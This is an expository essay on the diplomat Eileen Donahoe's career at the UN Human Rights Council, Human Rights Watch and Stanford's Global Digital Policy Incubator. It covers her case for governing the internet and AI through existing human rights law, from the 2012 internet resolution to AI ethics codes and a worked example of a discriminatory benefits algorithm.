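# Eileen Donahoe's career and the case for governing the internet and AI through human rights

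## From technology law to the UN Human Rights Council, to 2013

Eileen Chamberlain Donahoe is an American lawyer and diplomat who works on the rules for digital technology. She was the first US ambassador to the UN Human Rights Council, the body of 47 elected states in Geneva that debates human rights, passes resolutions and appoints investigators. She was later Director of Global Affairs at Human Rights Watch, co-founder and executive director of Stanford's Global Digital Policy Incubator (GDPI), and US Special Envoy for Digital Freedom under President Biden, according to *Eileen Donahoe*, a biography from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL).

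Donahoe argues that the internet and artificial intelligence need no new set of principles because international human rights law already supplies them, and that governments and companies still need to apply that law to digital technology. In a later essay on internet governance that extended this argument to AI, Donahoe called the Council's first resolution on the internet, from 2012, a "foundational moment".

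### The human rights framework

The argument relies on a body of declarations, treaties and principles that UN member states have built up since the Second World War. Its core is the International Bill of Human Rights, which consists of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and two covenants of 1966, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. The Declaration is a statement by the UN General Assembly, while the covenants are treaties, which legally bind only the states that ratify them. By 2012 the United States had ratified only the covenant on civil and political rights, and China only the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights.

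The most important provision for the internet is article 19, in both the Declaration and the covenant on civil and political rights. It protects the freedom to seek, receive and pass on information through any medium and across borders. The covenant also lets a state restrict expression, but only by law and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.

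A Human Rights Council resolution has much less legal weight than a treaty. No state ratifies it and no court can enforce it. But it records what governments were willing to accept in public, and the Council can use one to appoint a special rapporteur, an independent expert who investigates and reports, or a commission of inquiry that gathers evidence.

Treaties place duties on states, but private companies run most online services. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011 cover both. States must protect people from abuses by businesses through laws, policies and courts. Companies should respect human rights by avoiding harm in their own operations and dealing with harm that their products or partners help to cause. Victims need remedies, through a court or a complaints procedure. The principles are not a treaty, and they carry no legal penalty for companies that fail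 to meet them.

The Council endorsed the Guiding Principles while Donahoe held the US post, but the political scientist John Ruggie had drafted them under a UN mandate dating from 2005. Donahoe left them out when she listed the Council's achievements in a January 2013 speech. In the later essay, she called their adoption "a significant normative development" and complained that too few technology companies carried out serious human rights impact assessments.

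A human rights impact assessment is a study of how a product, service or policy may affect people's rights, done to help prevent or remedy harm. A company about to open a messaging service in a new country might ask which user data the police there can legally demand, who would be in danger if the police got it, and whether storing less would reduce the danger. The assessment is only useful if the company acts on it, so the Guiding Principles treat it as one step in a continuing process of due diligence, along with acting on the findings, tracking the results and reporting on them.

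### The route to Geneva

Donahoe's interest in human rights developed in China. After earning a degree in American studies at Dartmouth College, she went to Tianjin in 1981 to learn Mandarin. In the Stanford Lawyer alumni profile *Ambassador Eileen Chamberlain Donahoe* (2011), she recalled a Communist Party cadre who decided where she could go, and called this her first direct experience of government control over basic things in her life. She took a master's degree in theological studies at Harvard, returned to China in 1984 to study Chinese law in Shanghai, and then combined law and East Asian studies at Stanford.

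After clerking for a federal judge in California, Donahoe litigated intellectual property and commercial disputes for technology clients at Fenwick & West, a Silicon Valley firm. The US government's biography, *Eileen Chamberlain Donahoe, Former U.S. Ambassador to the Human Rights Council (2010-2013)*, also lists work with Amnesty International's Ginetta Sagan Fund and the Lawyers' Committee for Human Rights.

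She then took a doctorate in ethics and social theory at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley. Her 2006 dissertation, *Humanitarian Military Intervention: The Moral Imperative Versus the Rule of Law*, dealt with a conflict between the legal and ethical justifications for intervention. The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, yet there can be a strong moral case for using it to stop a massacre when the Council will not act. Donahoe continued this research at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, where she also studied UN reform.

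President Obama announced Donahoe's nomination on 9 November 2009. She was a political appointee with no earlier career in the diplomatic service. She had chaired the National Women for Obama Finance Committee, and a fundraiser at her home in February 2007 raised $453,000 for the campaign, according to The Almanac's *White House nominates Portola Valley resident Eileen Chamberlain Donahoe to UN ambassadorship* (2009). The Senate confirmed her by unanimous consent, along with a batch of other nominees, on 3 March 2010 (Congressional Record, *Executive Calendar*, 2010). Her official biography dates her service from 2010 to 2013. By 24 September 2013, Keith M. Harper, the nominee to succeed her, had appeared before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (*Testimony of Keith M. Harper*, 2013).

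### The Council that the United States had joined

The General Assembly created the Human Rights Council in 2006 to replace the discredited Commission on Human Rights. The Bush administration did not seek a seat and withheld part of the US dues to the UN in protest. Obama reversed the policy, and the United States won election to the Council on 12 May 2009. In *Testimony of Eileen Chamberlain Donahoe*, given at her confirmation hearing, Donahoe acknowledged two standing criticisms of the Council, that it was biased against Israel and that it habitually avoided serious abuses inside member states. Once in Geneva, she added that governments voted in regional blocs and would not criticise a neighbour, or sometimes anyone at all, for fear of being criticised themselves.

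Her first notable success was the creation of a special rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association. Many people expected China and others to block it, but Donahoe told Stanford Lawyer that the opponents let the proposal through without asking for a vote because they expected to lose. Adoption without a vote, as with the internet resolution, can therefore mean either that members agreed or that opponents expected to be outvoted.

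In February 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces attacked protesters in Libya, the Council met in special session, set up a commission of inquiry and called on the General Assembly to suspend Libya's membership. The Assembly did so within days, the first time it had suspended a sitting member. The next month the Council appointed a special rapporteur on Iran. On Syria, it sent a fact-finding mission and then created a commission of inquiry, which collected evidence of massacres for use in later prosecutions. In her January 2013 speech, *The HRC's effectiveness has increased dramatically*, Donahoe (2013) presented all this as proof that joining the Council had been worthwhile. She was defending her own government's policy, and most of the results she could point to were reports, evidence and public attention. She conceded that the situation in Syria was still getting worse after two years of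 Council action.

### The making of Resolution 20/8

The idea that people have the same rights online as offline predates the American campaign for it. UN officials told Reuters that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, had affirmed the principle since 2003 (*UN forum backs Web freedom after Arab Spring*, 2012). In a 2011 report, Frank La Rue, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, argued that the drafters of article 19 left room for later technologies by writing "any" media. The Council held its first panel discussion on free expression and the internet in February 2012. Donahoe's team had already hosted a conference in Geneva in March 2011 on extending the right of assembly to the internet.

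Sweden led the resolution. In *UN Human Rights Council Resolution on Internet*, an email to local chapters of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, Kummer (2012) called Sweden "the key driver", supported by a core group of the United States, Brazil, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey. Of the six, only the United States and Nigeria were then members of the Council, according to the sponsor list on the UN Human Rights Council's draft of 29 June. The other four could propose a text but not vote on it. The mix of regions was useful against bloc voting, and Tunisia could point to its own recent history. Its ambassador, Moncef Baati, told AFP, for *Human Rights Council backs Internet freedom* (2012), that the country's commitment came out of its 2011 revolution, in which social networks had helped to bring down the president.

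The main dispute in the drafting sessions was over limits on free speech. Several governments wanted "balance", meaning an explicit statement that free speech can threaten security or society and that states may restrict it. Seidler (2012), who took part, explains in *The United Nations Human Rights Council and the Internet Society* that the sponsors deliberately left out the limits, although human rights law allows some, because they wanted a short, high-level text that as many states as possible could accept. Kummer thought this omission was why Russia, China, Belarus, Bangladesh, Pakistan and South Africa did not co-sponsor it. Other states asked for references to internet governance and the digital divide, also unsuccessfully. Seidler had no right to propose wording, but he suggested the idea of an "open" internet to the drafters, a government delegate took it up, and the final text refers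 to the internet's "global and open nature".

While the talks continued, Donahoe (2012) argued on the State Department's blog that as people moved their economic, social and political lives online, governments had a responsibility to see that rights did not erode simply because people exercised them there. She wrote about Dlshad Othman, a Syrian engineer who helped citizen journalists communicate despite government surveillance.

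Sweden, Tunisia and Brazil introduced the text to the Council on 5 July 2012. According to UN Geneva's official summary of the meeting, *Council Appoints a Special Rapporteur on Belarus, Adopts 12 Resolutions* (2012), China's delegate regretted that the sponsors had not fully accepted its recommendations, and warned that gambling, pornography and hacking threatened the public, especially minors. Cuba's delegate objected that most people had no internet access and that a single country controlled the network. Both countries then joined the consensus, and the Council adopted the resolution without a vote.

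Some press accounts were imprecise about this. In *U.N. Human Rights Council Backs Internet Freedom*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, Sydell (2012) wrote that all 47 members voted in favour. AFP listed India among the opponents, but the UN Human Rights Council's report on the session lists India as a co-sponsor. Donahoe said there were 85 co-sponsors, 30 of them Council members.

At a press briefing with the other sponsors' ambassadors, Donahoe called the outcome "momentous". Intellectual Property Watch's *New UN Human Rights Council Resolution On Internet Rights* (2012) quoted her as saying that rights in the online world were now "as real as human rights in the off-line world". She told Reuters that China's decision to join was a significant move, and attributed it to an awareness that every economy would need the internet. She told NPR that complaints about American control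 of the network were often a ploy by governments that wanted to censor. That may be true of some of those governments, but the complaint had a basis in fact, because the US Department of Commerce then held the contract for managing the internet's central address system.

Donahoe's documented role is therefore as an advocate and coalition partner. The State Department claimed no larger role for the United States. Its fact sheet *Key U.S. Outcomes at UN Human Rights Council 20th Session* (2012), republished by the New Zealand outlet Scoop, named Sweden as the main sponsor and said that American diplomats had worked closely with it.

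### What the central sentence settled

The UN Human Rights Council's resolution *The promotion, protection and enjoyment of human rights on the Internet* (2012) has five operative paragraphs. The first contains the central sentence, "the same rights that people have offline must also be protected online", and singles out freedom of expression under article 19. The other four cover the internet's value for development, wider access, the work of the special rapporteurs and the Council's intention to return to the subject.

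After this, no government that had joined the consensus could easily argue that the internet lay outside human rights law. The sentence covers all rights, including privacy and association, though it names only expression. It also gave Donahoe's side a starting point in other negotiations. She told NPR that it came close to making human rights principles the foundation for all other international talks on the internet.

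The resolution settled much less about what the rights require. If the offline law applies online, so do the restrictions that article 19 permits, and a government that wants to block a website can still claim that security or public order makes it necessary. Keeping "balance" out of the text changed the emphasis but not the law. The disagreement returned in 2014, when China proposed amending a follow-up resolution to address the "responsibilities" of internet users. The Council rejected the amendment by 28 votes to 15, with 4 abstentions, according to Access Now, a digital rights group. On the blog International Law and the Internet (2012), the lawyer Matthias Kettemann reached much the same conclusion as Donahoe later would, that human rights did not need to be reinvented but that how far they reach online still had to be studied.

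The Council set up no monitoring body or penalties to enforce the resolution, and only encouraged existing rapporteurs to take the internet into account. The resolution might still have indirect effects. TechnoLlama's *UN Human Rights Council promotes Internet rights* (2012) suggested that human rights courts could use it to guide interpretation. Susan Crawford, a former technology adviser to Obama, told NPR that Western companies could cite it when a government pressed them to censor. Seidler, who had been in the room, found its real-world impact difficult to assess.

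In Crawford's example, companies are allies of their users. The resolution does not address companies that remove lawful speech or collect personal data for their own purposes. The Council directed its calls to states and did not mention the Guiding Principles it had endorsed a year earlier. The resolution did not help a user with a grievance against a platform unless a government chose to act.

The other gap concerned borders. Article 19 protects a message "regardless of frontiers", but under the covenant on civil and political rights a state owes its duties to people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. An email from Brazil may pass through an American server, where an American agency can read it. The 2012 sentence does not settle whether the United States then owes the Brazilian sender any privacy, and the US government had long held that the covenant did not bind it outside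 its own territory. Donahoe later wrote that in digital societies "extraterritorial reach is the default rather than the exception". The surveillance disclosures of 2013, the year she left Geneva, made the question urgent.

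## Human Rights Watch and the problem of borders, surveillance and private power, 2013 to 2016

After Geneva, Donahoe became director of global affairs at Human Rights Watch, which investigates and publicises abuses around the world. She represented it worldwide on foreign policy and concentrated on digital rights, cybersecurity and internet governance, according to Stanford CDDRL. She also joined a working group that was trying to bring human rights into cybersecurity policy, run by the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments committed to protecting human rights online. By then, Human Rights Watch was campaigning against surveillance by the US government, which she had represented in Geneva.

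### The Snowden disclosures

On 5 June 2013 the press began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. The first showed that the government had ordered the telephone company Verizon to hand over metadata, the records of who called whom and when, according to *Cross border Data Flows* (2014), testimony to a congressional subcommittee. Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the UN Human Rights Committee that the NSA was collecting such records from a significant portion of American telephone companies. The committee, a panel of independent experts that monitors the covenant on civil and political rights, is separate from the Human Rights Council, where governments sit.

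Reports followed that the United States had also spied on President Dilma Rousseff of Brazil and Chancellor Angela Merkel of Germany, so the question of borders that the Council had left open in 2012 now affected heads of government. President Obama defended NSA spying by saying it targeted only non-Americans. Cynthia Wong, writing for Human Rights Watch (2013), called this "cold comfort" for the hundreds of millions of internet users who were not American.

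The disclosures also damaged the American campaign for internet freedom, on which US officials said they had spent more than $125 million, as Sinha (2015) noted in *Better Privacy Protections Are a Key to U.S. Foreign Policy Coherence*. Wong was in Tunis when the Freedom Online Coalition met there two weeks after the first story, and she saw activists whom the coalition's governments claimed to support berate the United States. After it emerged in 2005 that Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities account data that led to a ten-year sentence for the journalist Shi Tao, the US government had pressed technology companies to behave better. Wong doubted that it could do so again with the same credibility. She also expected more governments to demand that companies store data locally, where officials could get at it, as Brazil and Russia were already debating.

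Donahoe had argued in Geneva that people keep their rights online, and her criticism of her former employer followed from this, since the American government had to respect those rights too. In *Human Rights in the Digital Age*, an essay for Just Security written soon after a UN vote on 18 December 2014, she listed the NSA's bulk surveillance of American citizens alongside Turkey's ban on Twitter, an Iranian death sentence for a Facebook post and China's rule that users give their real names. She did not claim that these were equally serious. She also objected on diplomatic grounds, because mass surveillance was damaging other countries' trust in the United States. As ambassador she had tried to practise what Hillary Clinton called "smart power", which means winning other countries' cooperation by earning their trust.

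### The three proposals of 2014

The essay proposed that the Human Rights Council appoint a special rapporteur on privacy, that the internet keep its multi-stakeholder governance, and that governments treat human rights as part of national security.

On 26 March 2015 the Council agreed without a vote to create the rapporteur, soon after the General Assembly had invited it to consider the idea in a resolution led by Brazil and Germany. More than 67 governments co-sponsored the Council's text, according to APC, a network of civil society groups, although the International Commission of Jurists, in *Right to Privacy* (2015), reported some difficulties in the negotiations. Donahoe told Human Rights Watch (2015) that there was now "someone to watch those that are watching us". The proposal was already on the UN's agenda when she supported it, and many organisations wanted it, so it is hard to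 say how much difference her essay made.

The rapporteur, initially appointed for three years, can review surveillance laws, recommend better ones and examine what companies owe their users under the UN Guiding Principles, but cannot order a government to stop surveillance. Some governments that had championed privacy soon failed to protect it themselves. Human Rights Watch later reported that Germany adopted a law in October 2016 allowing mass surveillance of non-citizens. At the time, Britain was legalising the bulk interception of traffic on undersea cables.

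Donahoe's second proposal concerned who makes the rules for the internet. Under multi-stakeholder governance, companies, engineers and civil society take part alongside governments. At ICANN, for example, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, governments mainly advise. The alternative is for states to decide, either separately at home or together in a body such as the International Telecommunication Union. Donahoe called this the "Westphalian" model, after the 1648 peace treaties associated with territorial sovereignty. She was thinking mainly of China, which claimed control over all infrastructure, data and content within its borders, a position now usually called cyber sovereignty.

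Donahoe argued that governments had not built the internet alone and could not make good technical decisions about it alone. She said an open network depended on engineers, and that civil society groups were best placed to defend users' rights. But the existing system had developed under American oversight, and Kenneth Roth, the director of Human Rights Watch, had warned in an article on the NSA that the agency's spying strengthened the case for national control. Such control, he wrote, would make it easier for governments to wall off their networks.

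Donahoe took part in an attempt to show that the multi-stakeholder model could produce results. In April 2014 Rousseff hosted NETmundial, a conference in São Paulo where governments, companies, engineers and civil society groups negotiated together. According to CircleID (2014), a website on internet policy, the conference produced an eight-page, non-binding statement whose principles included universal human rights. ICANN, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee and the World Economic Forum then launched the NETmundial Initiative to carry out these principles. On 30 June 2015 its council elected Donahoe as one of five co-chairs, alongside Jack Ma of Alibaba, Fadi Chehadé of ICANN, the Brazilian official Virgílio Almeida and the Brazilian academic Marília Maciel.

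Wolfgang Kleinwächter, the Initiative's special ambassador, described its aims and the objections to it in CircleID's *Quintett Leads Net Mundial Initiative (NMI)* (2015). The Initiative would collect solutions to policy problems, help developing countries take part and encourage countries to copy Brazil's practice of involving all these groups in making internet policy. Critics feared that it would compete with the UN's Internet Governance Forum, become a "UN security council for the Internet" or let big business capture the debate. Kleinwächter replied that it would make no policy, which answered the fear of capture but made the Initiative's purpose harder to explain.

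Donahoe took part in the council's meeting in Madrid in February 2016. The founders' support was due to end on 30 June. According to posts quoted by Domain Mondo (2016), Larry Strickling, a senior official in the US Department of Commerce, asked at the meeting why the Initiative should continue at all. An account of the meeting in CircleID (2016) conceded that the Initiative had given an "unhelpful impression" of working top-down. It also said the urgent need for a fallback had passed, because in December 2015 all 193 UN member states had endorsed the multi-stakeholder approach and renewed the Internet Governance Forum's mandate.

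In July 2015 the leaders of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa had also agreed to involve "relevant stakeholders", while upholding the role of national governments in regulating and securing the network. A government could therefore endorse multi-stakeholder governance in New York and still claim the final say at home, a claim Donahoe wanted to resist.

Donahoe's remaining proposal was to reject the choice that officials often presented between security and privacy, because the same networks carry everyone's traffic. If an agency weakens an encryption standard, or makes a company build a "back door" that lets officials read encrypted messages, criminals and foreign spies may find the weakness too. This makes power stations, banks and government offices less safe, as well as human rights activists. Other governments also copy the technique.

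This argument is strong against back doors but weaker against the collection of phone records revealed in the first Snowden story, because Verizon could hand over its records without making any network less secure. The case against that programme has to rest more on privacy, the fear of speaking freely and the loss of trust abroad. Donahoe made those arguments too, but an official who thinks bulk records help catch terrorists still faces a trade-off that she tended to deny.

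### Three strains on a territorial framework

In 2016 Donahoe returned to the subject in a two-part essay. In the first part, *So Software Has Eaten the World*, published by Just Security, she asked whether a human rights system built for territorial states could stay relevant, and named three sources of strain on it.

One problem was that data crosses borders. Governments could now spy on or hack people almost anywhere, and they had begun to claim authority over data wherever it was sent or stored, which produced overlapping and conflicting laws. Donahoe accepted that some of these laws were meant to protect citizens' privacy, but she considered rules that broke up the global network a threat to human rights, because activists depend on the network to publish evidence and find support abroad.

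Another problem was what she called the "digitization of everything". Phones, cars and household devices record where people go and whom they meet. In a democracy citizens are supposed to watch their government, and Donahoe asked whether constant recording was reversing this. People who know they may be tracked become more careful about what they say, search for and attend. For a dissident, a loss of privacy can lead to arrest or violence.

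The last was private power. Search companies influence what information people find, and a social network's terms of service limit what its users can say. Companies also own most of the infrastructure on which electricity and transport rely, so they help provide national security. Governments were also passing some of their own work to companies. Donahoe's example was the FBI's attempt that year to make Apple help it unlock an iPhone. She thought the Guiding Principles had not fully anticipated this shift, because they still placed the main duties on states.

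Donahoe's support for multi-stakeholder governance is in tension with this concern, because it gives companies a role in making the rules. If companies already govern speech without being accountable for it, giving them more influence could make the problem worse. Her answer was to include civil society groups as well, but these groups have far less money and cannot make a company follow their advice.

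The second part, Just Security's *Digital Disruption of Human Rights*, turned to harms in practice. Nearly six in ten people worldwide had no internet connection, and women and rural people were more likely to lack one. China reportedly employed two million people to monitor what its citizens did online, and was developing a credit rating that might later cover political behaviour. Democracies were also at fault: France had passed a vague counterterrorism law, Britain was considering a bill that would permit hacking abroad, and some members of the Freedom Online Coalition were asking for back doors. Donahoe was most troubled that repressive governments could copy these methods and cite them as precedent. Her last example was the December 2015 attack on a Ukrainian power plant, which showed that hacking could threaten physical safety.

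### Universal rights and territorial duties

Donahoe concluded from all this that the world needed no new human rights framework, only a "modified articulation" of how existing principles apply. Her main reason was that universality suits a network without borders. People have human rights because they are human, whatever their nationality and wherever they live. Donahoe thought that the system had been ahead of its time, and that its universality made it easier to apply to the internet than to the world of 1948.

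The argument correctly identifies who holds rights but does not settle who must respect them. In the first part of the essay, Donahoe acknowledged that many governments believe their obligations stop at their borders. She regarded this as a misunderstanding, but it was the US government's settled legal position. In 2015, Human Rights Watch and seven other groups were still asking it to recognise "unambiguously" that its duty to respect privacy applied abroad, in a joint submission to a UN review (BCJ, Access, ACLU, CDT, EFF, EPIC, HRW and PEN, 2015).

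Donahoe made a fairly modest demand of states, that they not violate the rights of people "whose rights they control anywhere". A state cannot protect a foreigner from crime in a country it does not govern, but it can refrain from reading that person's email, so a duty across borders is more workable than it may sound. Governments and courts still disputed whether the law imposed such a duty, and Donahoe's "modified articulation" already assumed that it did.

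### How far existing law can stretch

In *Digital Rights and the Outer Limits of International Human Rights Law* (2023), Yuval Shany, an international lawyer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and a former member of the UN Human Rights Committee, examined when adapting existing law becomes making new law. He found the law moving towards Donahoe's view on borders. When the committee reviewed the United States in 2014, it recommended that any interference with privacy be lawful, necessary and proportionate, whatever the nationality or location of the person under surveillance. In 2018 the committee took a similar approach to the right to life, extending a state's duties to people abroad if its actions have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on them.

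However, the committee's recommendations do not bind states as a court judgment would, and the European Court of Human Rights has been more cautious. The court accepts that states have duties abroad where they control territory or hold a person, but treats these cases as exceptions. It has rejected the idea that merely being able to interfere with someone's rights creates such duties, and remote surveillance often involves no control beyond that ability. Shany also warned of a backlash from states, citing a British bill meant to limit the effect of the court's rulings on military operations overseas.

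With Dafna Dror-Shpoliansky, Shany sorts digital rights into three "generations", according to how much of the old law they keep:

- **Old rights with new content.** Privacy once meant being left alone at home, and now also covers control over personal data, including data that is already public. Free expression online may call for more regulation than before, because harmful material can crowd out useful information. Shany calls this a "radical reinterpretation", and says that some of these rights may continue the original "in name only".
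- **New rights within the existing framework.** Examples are a right of access to the internet and a right not to be subject to automated decisions in important matters. They have no close offline equivalent, but states could still owe them to people in the usual way.
- **New holders of rights and duties.** Online identities could have rights separate from those of the people who created them, and technology companies could have human rights duties of their own. Shany regards this as a departure from the traditional framework, in which people have rights and states have duties.

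This supports Donahoe's claim that the framework need not be replaced, since the first two groups fit inside it. But it weakens her suggestion that the remaining work is mostly articulation, because a right that keeps only its name has changed in substance. Shany also thinks that in some cases stretching an old right would give "hopelessly inadequate" results, so a new one may be warranted. He takes that phrase from a 2018 report by the special rapporteur on privacy, the office that Donahoe had campaigned for. Donahoe later wrote that existing doctrine needed "creative adaptation", which is closer to Shany's description than her 2016 wording was.

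Shany also sees a risk in either choice. If lawyers declare the old rights unsuitable before new ones exist, users may have no protection in the meantime. If they keep relying on rights that fit badly, companies and governments may conclude that they can carry on as before.

Donahoe's distinction is weakest for private power. Existing law can require a government to regulate companies, and the committee told Italy in 2017 to ensure that its technology firms respected human rights when operating abroad. But a global company may depend little on any one state, which limits what that state can make it do. Placing human rights duties directly on companies would avoid this problem but, by Shany's account, would also depart from the traditional framework. The draft UN treaty on business and human rights that he describes would still leave regulation to states.

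## Stanford and the argument for governing AI through human rights, from 2017

After working at Human Rights Watch, Donahoe ran the Global Digital Policy Incubator (GDPI) at Stanford. Its principal investigator was Larry Diamond, a political scientist who studies democracy. In 2009 Diamond had started a programme on "liberation technology", which examined how technology helped democratic movements. GDPI replaced that programme and had a wider remit. Stanford CDDRL's *Hub for global digital policy launches at Stanford* listed its four areas of work as digital rights, digital security, governance that relies on AI, and cross-border internet governance. At the public launch on 6 October 2017, Hillary Clinton spoke about cyber warfare and fake news to an audience of over 500, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Clinton launches CDDRL’s Global Digital Policy Incubator*.

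In her introduction to the Global Digital Policy Incubator's 2017 conference report, Donahoe called democratic values and universal human rights "sacrosanct", but wrote that the Universal Declaration's wording and the legal doctrine for applying it "no longer meet the needs" of a digital society. This went further than the "modified articulation" she had asked for in 2016. This position is consistent with her claim that no new principles are needed, but only if one clearly distinguishes principles from doctrine. It also leaves most of the legal work to be done.

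The Global Digital Policy Incubator (GDPI) has mainly produced conferences and policy reports, including a 2018 report on free expression with the Canadian think tank CIGI, a report on councils to oversee social media, and two reviews of national AI strategies. Its research priorities now include international trends in AI governance and technical methods for aligning AI with democratic norms, according to its *GDPI People*. Donahoe is now an affiliated scholar. Charles Mok, a former Hong Kong legislator, wrote most of the recent items in GDPI's *What's New?*, on subjects such as Taiwan's undersea cables and Japan's approach to governing AI.

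### Disinformation and the conduct of platforms

GDPI's early work focused mostly on disinformation, after foreign campaigns to influence elections in the United States and France. Germany responded in 2017 with the Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, which threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they did not remove "evidently criminal" content within 24 hours.

In *Protecting Democracy from Online Disinformation Requires Better Algorithms, Not Censorship*, Donahoe objected that the law made companies, rather than courts, decide what was criminal. Fear of fines would also lead companies to delete lawful posts. Within two weeks of the law's adoption, members of the Russian parliament had proposed a bill that cited it as a model. Donahoe wanted platforms to remove criminal speech when a court ordered them to, and otherwise to be accountable for their own algorithms when these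 promoted content to profit from users' attention.

The distinction is useful because ranking posts is the company's own conduct, unlike writing them. But courts are slow, and a system that waits for a judge would miss most items. At the GDPI launch, the historian Timothy Garton Ash asked how anyone could monitor billions of items a day in 200 languages.

Before the 2020 US election, Donahoe asked platforms to do more themselves about political disinformation. In her article for The Hill, *Internet platforms should exercise their own free expression to protect democracy*, she pointed out that the First Amendment restrains the government and not private companies, which may therefore label, demote or remove such disinformation, even when it comes from elected officials. She argued that free expression includes the freedom to receive information and form opinions, which large amounts of false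 information can damage. In return, she said, platforms should publish the rules by which they promote content, and governments should find ways to check that platforms apply their rules fairly.

Donahoe also described a platform's rules as the company's own free expression. This view draws more on American constitutional law than on the covenant on civil and political rights, which protects individuals. It also gives wide discretion, with transparency as the main check, to the companies whose unaccountable power had worried her in 2016.

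### The case against starting again

By 2019 Google, Microsoft and several non-profit groups had published ethical principles for AI. Donahoe and Metzger (2019) welcomed these efforts in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, but thought each dealt with only part of the problem and none had authority over anyone who had not helped write it. Megan MacDuffee Metzger was GDPI's associate director for research.

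ARTICLE 19, a free expression group named after an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, presented more evidence against ethics codes in *Governance with teeth* (2019). After employees protested about Project Maven, which used AI to improve the targeting of US military drones, Google published a set of AI principles but did not disclose how much they affected its decisions. It later appointed an ethics board and dissolved it within days. ARTICLE 19 also cited an experiment in which telling software engineers to consider a professional code of ethics had no observed effect on their work.

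Donahoe and Metzger claimed that human rights law does better in four ways: it puts people at the centre, covers most of the harms that worry the public, assigns duties and has worldwide legitimacy.

An assessment based on human rights starts with what a system does to people, however accurate or profitable it is. Critics say this focus on individuals misses larger patterns. Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, cites the historian Samuel Moyn's description of human rights as a "powerless companion" to growing inequality. Su favours a role for human rights law but accepts that it may not address the economic causes of some AI harms. If automation removes a million jobs, for example, the law can require the state to keep people out of destitution, but it does not determine how the profits are shared.

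**Breadth.** Donahoe and Metzger matched articles of the Declaration to concerns about AI:

| Article | Right | Concern about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Equal protection and non-discrimination | Biased data and unfair automated decisions |
| 3 | Life and personal security | Weapons that escape human control, and an arms race to build them |
| 8 to 11 | Effective remedy and due process | Opaque decisions for which nobody answers |
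| 12 | Privacy | Mass collection of personal data |
| 19 | Free expression and access to information | Algorithms that moderate and select what users see |
| 20 and 21 | Association, assembly and democratic participation | Effects on civic groups and elections |
| 23 and 25 | Work and an adequate standard of living | Displacement of workers |

Some matches are closer than others. Article 2 prohibits discrimination outright, while the authors say only that articles 23 and 25 "can guide" decisions about displaced workers.

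One objection to a list this general is that its standards are too vague to use. In *AI governance and human rights*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Jones (2023) responds that human rights are clearer than newly written ethical principles because lawyers have spent 70 years working out what the rights mean. That is true of much of the law, but hard cases remain. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), researchers had language models judge whether chatbot answers violated particular articles. The models made mistakes mainly in cases that depended on context, where human annotators also disagreed.

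Donahoe and Metzger argued that no ethics code sets out the duties of states and companies as fully as human rights law and the UN Guiding Principles do. But the Guiding Principles, like company codes, are voluntary, so human rights law improves on those codes mainly where a state is willing to act. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) concedes that even a new international system would ultimately rely on national enforcement. Donahoe and Metzger called for "clear consequences" when governments and companies fail to comply, but did not say which body should impose them.

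GDPI's research found little sign that governments were preparing to do so. *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger, 2021) examined the strategies that governments had adopted before March 2021, except four with no authoritative English translation. Most mentioned human rights, usually in passing, and almost none explained how to protect them, though they were often detailed on other subjects. The review suggested that some governments gave rights a low priority, some feared losing a competitive advantage, and others did not know what a strategy that respected rights would look like. The articulation that Donahoe recommends would help only the last group.

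Donahoe and Metzger argued that human rights law has legitimacy because it rests on decades of global consensus, and even governments that violate it tend to defend themselves in its language. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) points out that the committee that drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights included members from China, Chile, the Soviet Union, Lebanon and India, which weakens the charge that the rights are purely Western. But the Soviet Union abstained in the final vote, and the paper concedes that states apply the framework in "vastly different ways". *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that states still differ over individual and collective rights and the status of minorities. Bradley and colleagues warned that some governments may put human rights into an AI strategy just to make it look respectable.

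Donahoe gives a better answer in her undated essay on human-centric internet governance. She wrote that governments could not now agree on a comprehensive new set of principles, especially one with as rich an idea of human dignity as the existing framework, so anyone who gives that framework up is likely to end up with less. This holds even if much of the consensus is verbal, since critics can still quote a government's own commitments back at it. The argument supports keeping the framework but does not show that the framework is enough.

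Donahoe and Metzger also proposed that platforms explain how their algorithms select content and let users opt out, as Twitter had recently done. They said developers should practise "human rights by design", which means assessing a product's effects while building it. They also said governments should examine AI systems before buying them, and universities should teach human rights to engineers and technology to future policymakers.

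### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a government agency buys an AI system that decides 10,000 claims for benefits. It wrongly rejects 300 of the 2,000 claimants from an ethnic minority (15%) and 200 of the 8,000 others (2.5%). Minority claimants are a fifth of the total but three fifths of the 500 people wrongly refused.

Article 2, on discrimination, applies to the difference, and article 25, on an adequate standard of living, applies to the loss of income. If claimants cannot find out why the system rejected them, or cannot challenge the result, articles 8 to 11 also apply.

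The state has the main duty, even though it did not build the system. It should find the cause of the gap, tell claimants how it reached its decisions, let an official with the authority to change those decisions reconsider them, and pay the 500 what it owes them. It should also have tested the system on old cases before using it. In a country that has not ratified the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, such as the United States, the claim to the benefit itself is weaker, but the covenant on civil and political rights still forbids discrimination.

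The vendor should have compared error rates between groups before the sale and told the agency what it found. It should now correct the system and help remedy the harm. Because the Guiding Principles are voluntary, the agency needs to write these duties into the contract.

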